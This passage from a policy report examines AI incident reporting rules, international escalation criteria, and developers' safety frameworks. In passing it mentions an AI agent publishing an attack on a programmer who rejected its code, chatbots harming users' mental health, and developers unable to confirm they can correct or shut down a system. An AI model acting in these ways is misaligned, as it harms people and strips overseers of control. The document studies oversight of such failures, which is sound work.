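Only the last covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. The developer in the water example would have had no incident to report, and even some real break-ins by AI agents may fall outside the definition.

New York uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This gives developers less room to delay a report by continuing to investigate.

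Both states come closer to early warning by also requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. Summaries are normally due every three months, although a company can propose another reasonable schedule, which in New York the state must accept. A model could reach a dangerous level the day after one summary and go unmentioned until the next. If capabilities double every four months, they would advance by three-quarters of a doubling in those three months.

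Neither California nor New York has created the kind of clearinghouse O'Brien and colleagues wanted. California's officials may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, and New York's may send them to other government bodies, but neither law requires officials to tell anyone who could repair a system. Both states will publish summaries with companies' names removed, but these will be too late to help in an emergency because they will appear only once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

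The penalties apply only to the large developers. The maximum fine for a missed report is $1 million in California. In New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. For companies with billions in revenue, the embarrassment of a lawsuit may matter more than the fine.

### The American voluntary framework

US federal policy has moved away from mandatory reporting. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to give the government some of their test results, and O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to put a stronger version into law. Congress did not do so, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

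In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

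Little else is known about how the framework works. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So outsiders can't tell whether a worrying result would reach a water company or a software maker, or only the officials deciding whether to release the model.

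Thirty days is also a short time. A government that tested a model in one to two weeks, as METR does at its fastest, would have 16 to 23 days left to warn defenders, who would have to finish their repairs in that time unless the developer agreed to wait.

### Reporting before the danger level

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes that developers start reporting much earlier. A precursory capability is a skill that a more dangerous one requires. Apollo arranges these skills in zones that lead towards a "red line", where the risk becomes unacceptable. A developer would tell a government AI safety institute about each precursor as soon as it found it, before releasing the model. Officials would guard the information more closely the nearer the zone was to the red line, and could alert foreign institutes with good enough security.

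For a cyberattack, the zones might follow its steps, from finding a software flaw to carrying out the whole operation unaided. This resembles the stricter version of Cremer and Whittlestone's causal graph, except that someone must send a message when a milestone is reached.

Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues that if officials respond only to sudden jumps, many small improvements can add up to a dangerous model without any one of them prompting a response. Earlier reports would help with this problem.

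But a model can have a skill needed for an attack and still be unable to carry one out. Many models can find software flaws but couldn't attack a hospital, so most early reports would concern models that never become dangerous. A clearinghouse with 15 staff and 1,000 reports a year would handle about 67 per person. The staff could manage if most early-zone reports needed only a line in a register and nobody treated them as accusations.

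### Outside researchers and employees

Independent researchers may find problems that a developer has missed or would rather not mention. O'Brien and colleagues reported that AI companies often had too few people to handle reports of such problems and no obvious place to send them. A researcher who gets no answer may post the finding online, where attackers can read it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want companies to say how quickly they will reply and what they will do with a report.

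*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, including ordinary safety or privacy failures as well as dangerous capabilities. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. A shared centre would send each report to everyone it concerned, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

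The state laws give outsiders a smaller role. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents in both California and New York, but officials only have to review reports from developers. This keeps a small office from being overwhelmed by weak reports, though officials could also miss a correct warning from a researcher. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving known experts an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue.

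Employees can see more than outsiders, but they risk their jobs by speaking. California forbids frontier developers to punish or silence staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when those staff report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The staff must have reasonable cause for that belief, and they can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee who reports through it monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

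The protection is narrow. An engineer who finds a danger while working on something else can rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of the rules, but may be unprotected if the danger breaks no rule. The special protection also covers only employees, so it leaves out contracted testers, who may be the first to see a dangerous result. New York dropped its planned whistleblower protections from the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors, to people who report breaches of the Act.

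### Secrecy, liability and delay

A warning that reaches many people is hard to keep secret. Suppose each organisation that receives the details of a dangerous capability has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them. If 20 organisations know, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, and if 200 know, it is about 87 per cent. If the full details go to every hospital or water company, attackers will probably see them.

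That is a good reason to send different people different information, but not to delay the first report. Adding a recipient with good security raises the risk of a leak only slightly, and gives defenders time they would otherwise lose. Once details of a flaw are public, attackers may need only hours, as the break-in attempts on refrigeration controllers showed. California's normal limit of 15 days is far too long when an attack has already started, and even New York's 72 hours may be too long.

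Companies may also keep quiet because they worry that officials will leak their trade secrets, that a regulator will use a report against them, or that sharing test results with competitors will break antitrust law. O'Brien and colleagues would reduce the risk of leaked trade secrets by leaving model designs, training data and training methods out of reports. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour so that companies can exchange safety information without facing an antitrust case. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but don't give companies immunity for the conduct they report. This seems the right balance, because a company that could escape responsibility by reporting its own negligence would have less reason to be careful.

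Fear of liability can also lead companies to report too much. If the law is vague about what counts as dangerous, they may protect themselves by reporting everything, and the clearinghouse will struggle to find the reports that matter. Defining more precisely what counts as dangerous would help more than increasing the fine.

A government that runs the clearinghouse may also be tempted to use the capabilities reported to it, such as a model's ability to break into foreign power stations. The United States already has a process for deciding whether to disclose the software flaws it discovers or keep them for its own intelligence work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government reassure other countries that it won't turn a reported capability into a weapon, but foreign governments would have little way to check. An independent clearinghouse might be easier to trust, though it would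 have less power to make anyone act.

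## When should a warning cross borders, and who would receive it?

Officials can handle many AI incidents within their own country, but they need to involve other governments when harm is spreading abroad, when only somebody abroad can stop it, or when the same failure could soon happen elsewhere. Escalation means passing a warning to a higher or international level because its first recipient cannot handle it alone. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when to escalate an AI incident and set out its own.

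### Eight criteria and three outcomes

The team collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the reporting rules of other fields, and reduced them to eight. An assessor takes the criteria in order and stops as soon as one settles the outcome. If the outcome is "escalate", countries mobilise together. If it is "alert", they share information or offer help. "Discard" means that the incident needs no international response.

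1. Was AI a cause? If not, the assessor discards the incident. If nobody can tell yet, it stays open while people investigate.
2. Is the AI system in scope? Some laws leave out military uses, but Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. Does the incident call for immediate escalation? It does if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also does if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that they are contained, or if a developer cannot confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Nobody need have been harmed.
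4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor combines incidents that share a cause and fall close together: within about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. How bad is the harm? The assessor checks that it is of a recognised kind, such as physical harm, financial loss or loss of privacy, then rates it from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") leads to escalation.
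6. Must countries work together to stop the harm spreading? The assessor escalates if two or more countries have confirmed harm. Harm still spreading across borders also leads to escalation if it is irreversible or if someone abroad must act to contain it, and otherwise to an alert.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, the assessor escalates even though the incident itself is contained.
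8. Was it a near miss? The assessor sends an alert if the harm would have reached level 4 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Anything left over is discarded.

Gomez and colleagues left out intent because assessors rarely know it at the start, and because a dangerous outbreak matters to other countries whether it is natural or deliberate.

To judge whether harm is irreversible, an assessor asks whether anyone can halt the process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. The answers can differ widely. For example, an AI company can block a website full of false articles in a day, but if its model has already learned from them, the company may have to retrain it. Public trust could take years to recover, if it recovers at all. Early in an incident, the assessor uses the worst estimate that fits the evidence and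 revises it later, because rating the harm too low could waste the only time available to act.

The criterion about spread sets no minimum level of harm. If scammers used the same AI-generated picture of a lost puppy to cheat one person in Florida and another in Ireland, an assessor following the rules literally would have to escalate the case. Popular AI systems are available almost everywhere, so many minor harms would qualify. Requiring a rating of at least 3 would exclude most of them.

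### Ten incidents put through the criteria

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten real or alleged incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Level 4 harm |
| Users of the social network X made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok, without their consent | Escalate | Harm in many countries |
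| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border spread, with irreversible harm |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe on a larger scale |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
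| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made articles and videos | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 harm in total |
| A Russian network planted false articles for AI developers to absorb as training data | Escalate | Level 4 to 5 harm in total |

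The Grok case, from January 2026, shows how several criteria work together. AI was plainly a cause and the system was in scope, but none of the conditions for immediate escalation applied. At the peak, users were making about 6,700 images an hour, and any one image might have rated only 2 or 3 for severity. The assessors combined the images because they had a common cause, but the total still came to only level 3 in each category of harm, which was not enough for escalation. They escalated the case for its spread instead, because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations, which was good evidence of harm in more than one country.

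In the ricin case, authorities in Gujarat seized chemicals and arrested a doctor who already knew some toxicology in November 2025. There was no public evidence that he had used AI, so the assessors discarded the case at the first criterion. They also considered a hypothetical version of the plot with proof that an AI model had helped make the poison. That version would have passed the first two criteria and triggered immediate escalation at the third.

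The incident therefore calls for either no response or the most urgent one, depending on whether AI was involved. The evidence would be in chat records held by the police or an AI company. Under the framework's own rule, an assessor who can't tell whether AI was involved should keep the incident open, but the designers discarded it. They then asked whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status, which it clearly does, at least for suspected weapons cases.

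The Canadian case is also awkward to discard. OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity but had not judged the danger credible and imminent enough to tell the police. Discarding the case follows the rules because the AI system didn't cause the shooting. But someone running an early-warning system would want to study this kind of failure, in which a possible warning went no further.

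### A test by the framework's own designers

Gomez and colleagues chose the criteria, picked the incidents and judged the results. No outside group had decided beforehand which incidents deserved escalation, so nobody can calculate how often the framework is wrong. The ten incidents include at most nine distinct ones, because the planting of false articles was part of the Russian influence campaign.

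The designers are also inconsistent. They rate the combined harm from the Grok images at level 3 in the test results and at level 4 to 5 in their discussion. They propose no exclusions for military AI, yet they discard the Israeli case as military, although they consider it the most severe of the ten. They suggest referring such cases to another body in future. Since one team gave the same incident two ratings, teams in different countries will probably differ more. The two experts who rated severity for MIT's incident tracker agreed only weakly.

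Hindsight also made the test easier, because an official on the second day of an incident wouldn't know how many regulators would investigate. A harder test would give several teams only the information available in the first few days and compare their decisions. The exercises that Gomez and colleagues recommend for policymakers, developers and members of the public could be run this way.

Even so, the exercise helped find faults. For example, the severity scale doesn't allow a higher rating when the victims are children, so the assessors rated images of children the same as images of adults.

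### Why reporting rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules that cause officials to miss incidents or learn of them late.

Many rules require a report only once harm is confirmed. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but be unable to find out what the thief does with them. People harmed by the thief may not know about the theft. If the law requires a report only when the theft has led to a death, the developer has no duty to give an early warning, even though no other organisation could give one.

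Another problem is that officials judge incidents one at a time. The Grok images looked much less serious individually than together. Patterns that involve several companies are even harder to detect, because no company sees the others' records. The Russian campaign left hardly any trace in AI developers' systems, and intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors had to piece it together. Some of the links emerged months or years later, after a 30- or 90-day window would have closed.

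Some thresholds are legal concepts that nobody can measure quickly. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, one ground for a report is an infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues want officials and developers to agree on measurable substitutes in advance. In a shorter account, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado argue that even imperfect working definitions would be a usable start.

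The remaining problem is that the rules assume an incident is an event with a beginning, which many continuing harms don't have.

The enacted laws mostly support this reading. The AI Act's serious incidents all require harm, except for breaches of fundamental rights. Three of the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53 also require harm. Citing SB 53's whistleblower chapter, Gomez and colleagues say in one passage that a theft of model weights is also reportable if it results in property damage. But the definition that governs developers' own reports covers only death and injury, which makes their point slightly stronger.

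In Europe, warnings depend less on confirmed harm than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident alone suggests. The EU's Code of Practice counts the theft of a model's weights as a reportable cybersecurity breach, and the EU's scientific panel can send alerts before any harm occurs. The gap in early warning is therefore widest for companies outside the Code and for events that don't look like security breaches, such as a model giving expert help with a weapon.

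### Harm without a starting date

A standing condition is a continuing harm spread over many people, with no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues use psychological harm from chatbots as their main example. OpenAI's figures imply that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might weaken a user's grip on reality or independent judgement. It found severe potential in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

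These figures don't show how much harm the chatbots caused. Some people in any population of hundreds of millions will have symptoms of psychosis, and Anthropic measured the potential for harm, not what happened to users afterwards. But moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and the increase needs explaining.

Under the eight criteria, a harm of this kind would always qualify for escalation, because people in many countries use the same chatbots every day. A constant warning soon becomes useless, but if officials ignored the harm because it was always there, they would not notice it getting worse.

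Gomez and colleagues propose that officials escalate when the rate changes abnormally. Banks already treat fraud this way. They expect some losses every week, compare them with a normal level and report when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Before anyone could set a tolerance for AI, companies would have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic now measure different things, and then measure it continuously instead of publishing occasional studies.

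Suppose the normal level is 7 affected users in every 10,000 and the tolerance is 25 per cent. An alert would be due at 8.75 in 10,000. For a service with 800 million weekly users, that is a rise from 560,000 affected people to 700,000. A sudden rise after the release of a new model would also be better evidence that the model was responsible than the normal level would be.

Officials should compare each month's rate with a fixed earlier period as well as with the month before. If they used only the month before, a rise of 5 per cent a month would never set off the alert, although after a year the rate would be 80 per cent higher. As with incident counts, the total can grow while the rate stays steady, so officials need a tolerance for the total too. A company that improved its detection software might also report a jump when nothing had changed for its users.

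A tolerance can make the existing level of harm seem acceptable just because it is normal. National regulators still have to decide whether 560,000 people a week is too many. They and their neighbours would learn from an escalation that the problem had become worse.

### Diseases, radiation and bank failures

Governments have already agreed to report some dangers to one another. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, require countries to report even a single case of certain diseases to the World Health Organization (WHO): smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new type. Countries must report any other outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it if officials judge that at least two of these are true: it is serious, it is unusual, it is likely to spread abroad, or it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel and trade.

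The AI framework's conditions for immediate escalation come from the same idea. However, there is no test for "expert-level" help with a weapon comparable to the laboratory test for smallpox, so two governments could read the same conversation with a model and disagree about whether the model gave such help.

States have followed the health rules unevenly. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. They asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. South Africa was much quicker to report the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. A government that expects flight bans has a reason to delay its next report. Governments could also delay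 reporting dangerous AI models if the first country to report one saw others ban its companies' products.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station, more than 1,000 kilometres away, had detected the radiation. States that join the convention must immediately report accidents that could expose people in other countries to dangerous radiation, but they don't always do so. In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility, and no government reported an accident.

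These individual failures are better known than the many reports that arrived without trouble, but they show the value of monitoring that doesn't depend on the country at fault. Other countries can detect radiation that drifts over their borders, whether or not the government responsible admits to it. A stolen model leaves no such trace, so a treaty on AI incidents would rely more on honest reporting than the nuclear convention does.

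The EU's rules for financial firms are a better guide to recognising patterns. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a firm must report a major computer failure. The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and effects in two or more member states. Smaller failures can count together as a major one if they have a common cause, occur within six months and jointly meet the standard for a major incident. Gomez and colleagues describe the first two conditions as alternatives, but the detailed regulation requires both. For example, if the same fault caused a bank's AI fraud filter to lock out 40,000 clients on three occasions in four months, the total of 120,000 would pass the client threshold even though no single failure did.

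A six-month window would suit AI better than 30 days, given how slowly the Russian campaign came to light. Compliance should also be easier to secure, because DORA binds firms that supervisors can inspect and punish, whereas nobody has the same power over a government that keeps quiet about a national AI company.

### Who could receive the warning?

Gomez and colleagues explain when to escalate a warning but leave open which institution should be responsible. No existing body has everything a good recipient would need: a clear mandate to pass on warnings, members in the countries at risk, access to evidence, and staff who could act within hours.

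| Possible recipient | Mandate | Membership | Access to evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion between governments and others | Open to all UN member states | None of its own, though the UN's scientific panel can inform it | Met for two days in July 2026 |
| International network of national AI institutes | Joint testing and shared methods | Ten founding members, including the EU but not China | Some members test leading models before release | Could be quick, but tests take days or weeks |
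| OECD | Economic policy, AI principles and definitions of incidents | 38 mostly rich countries | Mainly news reports of incidents | Collects reports daily, but agreements take longer |
| British plan for the G20 | Common principles and standards, including incident reporting | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Would depend on companies and national institutes | Agreement planned for November 2027 |
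| Proposed monitoring network within the UN system | Sharing information on capabilities and incidents, and joint tests | Intended to be global | Would depend on disclosure by companies and states | Does not exist yet |

The Global Dialogue has the widest membership, bringing in companies and researchers as well as governments. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), co-chair Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, called the Dialogue the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. But it is a conference, and a tester who discovers a dangerous capability in October can't wait for a meeting the following July. The Dialogue would be a better place to agree on what countries must report than to receive the reports.

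The institutes have technical staff, and their network has run a joint exercise to test AI agents, but members have no general duty to warn countries outside the network. Even the stronger institutes are small compared with the industry they study. Infostart's *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, said in December 2026 that companies spend $2 trillion a year on AI, while Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of £80 million, roughly one part in 20,000 of that amount. Much of the $2 trillion presumably goes on chips and buildings, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in expertise, but an institute of that size can't examine every important model.

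The OECD already has shared definitions and a large collection of incidents, which would help officials recognise a pattern. But it learns of most incidents from the press, after the harm has happened. The existing databases also rely heavily on English-language news. Gomez and colleagues found that the documented cases of psychological harm were concentrated in American reporting, even though the chatbots are used worldwide. An assessor using those databases would probably undercount the countries affected.

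### The British plan for 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, as NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* reports. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that he pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 set up small working groups to agree on principles that each country then put into practice.

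Burnham later told MPs that he hopes leaders will agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. Under his proposals, people would keep control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would check how companies manage risk, and the public would share the benefits. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that the AI Security Institute is expected to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

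A duty to report incidents would be a real advance if other countries could see the reports. But the plan, as Burnham described it, is about standards, and a standard for reports doesn't create an office to receive them. The plan is also slow. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, those tasks will be nearly eight times as long by the time the leaders meet in Manchester.

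The United States is a serious obstacle. In September 2026 every G20 member endorsed its non-binding "Carolina Principles", which advise governments against creating new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Leaders were due to adopt them formally in December. A small office that only passed on warnings might not count as a regulator, and Britain could instead give the work to an existing body. But either body would still need American support to get American companies to share evidence. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and the tight timetable among its difficulties.

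### A monitoring network for every country

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a monitoring network within the UN system or a similar multilateral framework. Companies, governments and others would share information about safety incidents and the capabilities of leading models. Countries would also run regular joint tests and publish the results. A related proposal would let countries act together in an emergency, for instance by suspending dangerous research.

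The strongest argument for such a network is that most countries are missing from the current arrangements. The World Internet Conference, citing UN figures, reports that 118 of the 193 UN member states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, and only seven countries took part in all of them. Joint tests for risks such as biological weapons involve only a few states. But as Metreweli said in CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere." For example, a criminal can use a model against a hospital in a country that takes no part in these tests.

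A universal body could also include the United States and China, where almost all the leading developers are. A warning from only one of them is easy to dismiss. Business Standard reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI. If American officials announced that a free Chinese model was dangerous, many governments might wonder whether the officials were protecting the public or American companies. They could have the same doubts about a Chinese warning about an American model.

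But the proposed network would depend on developers and governments disclosing information they would rather keep private. Joining the UN's discussions does not give a country access to a company's test results. The World Internet Conference notes that international negotiations usually take years, while AI systems change within weeks or months.

### A small group, and the countries outside it

A small group of capable states could start sharing warnings sooner. It would also find it easier to keep the details of a dangerous capability secret, because fewer recipients might leak them. Members could check one another's results, which a government with no testers can't do. The G7 countries have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

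A group without China would have little knowledge of Chinese developers, whose models anyone can download. *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that Metreweli wants the West to agree with China on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and testing, even if the two sides agree on little else. A hotline needs no shared law or new institution, so it could probably begin before the Manchester summit. It would help only the governments at either end unless they had promised to warn others.

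Countries that can't test models have the most to lose from such an arrangement. The UN's scientific panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, are in this position. They can't tell whether a warning is exaggerated, or whether the absence of one means a model is safe. Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador and the other co-chair of the Global Dialogue, told UN News that the concentration of leading developers in two countries leaves the rest with many questions.

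Like the water companies in the clearinghouse example, these countries don't need everything the testers know. Officials in Kenya or Paraguay could act on a list of vulnerable products, advice on protecting them and an estimate of how soon an attack might come. Capable states could keep the technical evidence within a small group, while a universal body sent practical warnings to all countries. To make the warnings credible, two institutes from rival countries could repeat the test and sign the result. If the rivals refused to cooperate, an institute in a third country could run the test instead, if the developer gave it access.

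The body sending the warnings would also have to know which countries needed help to act on them. Gomez and colleagues include a question about whether the affected country can respond, but their decision rule for that criterion doesn't use the answer. They say that a lack of capacity should be grounds for an international alert, but that nobody yet has the data to assess capacity. Under the health regulations, countries report each year on 15 capacities, using 35 indicators. A similar form for AI could cover dependence on AI in essential services, the staff available and the ability to investigate an incident. Governments would fill it in themselves, so some would overstate how prepared they are, but it would at least give the people sending a warning the name and telephone number of someone to contact.

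Countries without a testing institute should be able to send warnings as well as receive them. Such a country may be the first to see a harm, especially if it happens in a language that developers rarely check. Its officials would need somewhere to report the harm, and a right to an answer from the company that made the model and from the government of the country where it was made.

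## How can a warning be tied to a response in advance?

People who receive a warning about AI often have reasons not to act on it. Stopping work on a model is expensive, the evidence is usually disputed, and a rival may carry on. If the recipients agree on a response before anyone knows whose product it will affect, they have less to argue about when the warning comes, and everyone else can see if they do nothing.

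The agreement has to specify the trigger, who judges whether it has been reached, what happens next, by when, and what must be true before things go back to normal. A developer might promise, for example, that if a model takes over a practice hospital network in at least half of 40 attempts, an outside institute will check the result within five days. If the institute confirms it, the developer will close public access within 24 hours. Without a named judge, the developer will probably judge itself, and without a deadline, it can delay indefinitely without breaking the promise.

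The condition for ending the response is easy to neglect. Alaga and Schuett suggest in their 2023 paper, *Coordinated pausing*, that it might need to be stricter than the trigger. One good reason is that test scores vary by chance. A model that truly succeeds half the time will score below 50 per cent in about 44 per cent of 40-attempt tests, so if 50 per cent were the threshold for both starting and ending the response, a developer could repeat the test until the model scored below it. If the model had to score below 30 per cent before access reopened, it would pass by chance in less than 1 per cent of tests.

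### What developers have promised

Most existing promises are in AI companies' own safety frameworks, which describe how they will recognise and handle catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 now gives these frameworks some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they breach it, though it is unclear what would count as a breach.

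Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To get a full score, a company would have to meet every criterion to the highest standard.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
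| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
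| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The frameworks are strongest on decision-making. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. The frameworks define triggers much less clearly. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could check, and seven scored 10 per cent or less for saying how often they would test. For serious steps such as pausing, most frameworks use phrases like "may consider". No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

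A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so better promises are possible. But companies can also weaken their promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's third version allows the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. If every company did this, each could take a little more risk than the last without breaking its own rules.

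The scores measure only companies' documents, so a company that writes little could still behave well, and one that writes a lot could behave badly. SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent, but another ranking they cite gave it 5 per cent because that ranking counted more than the written framework. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

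### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to pledge that the company would stop training any model that reached a set level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The third version, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

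In return, the company promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports with outside review. It also separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument has some merit, because if a rival's model is already helping criminals, withholding a similar one does little to protect their victims.

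Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly, but argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on and made future agreements harder to trust. In a companion post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals.

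Both may be right about the old policy. A promise to stop alone was probably always going to be hard to keep, but its value lay in the company keeping it anyway. Anthropic could also have foreseen competition when it made the promise and written in an exception then, so that others would have known when they could rely on the promise.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

The revised policy still has thresholds, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the one concerning AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says is not close. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate.

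To count, the doubling must plausibly be due in substantial part to automated research, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expectations is a strength because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

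The August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold, but 1.97 is only 0.03 below it, and the uncertainty in any such measurement is far larger than that. Outsiders also cannot check the November decision properly, because Anthropic redacted forecasts for its future models.

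Anthropic then mostly continued with its existing plans. It intends to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). One planned safeguard, an automated search for ways around the filters on biological and chemical weapons, had been ready since 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

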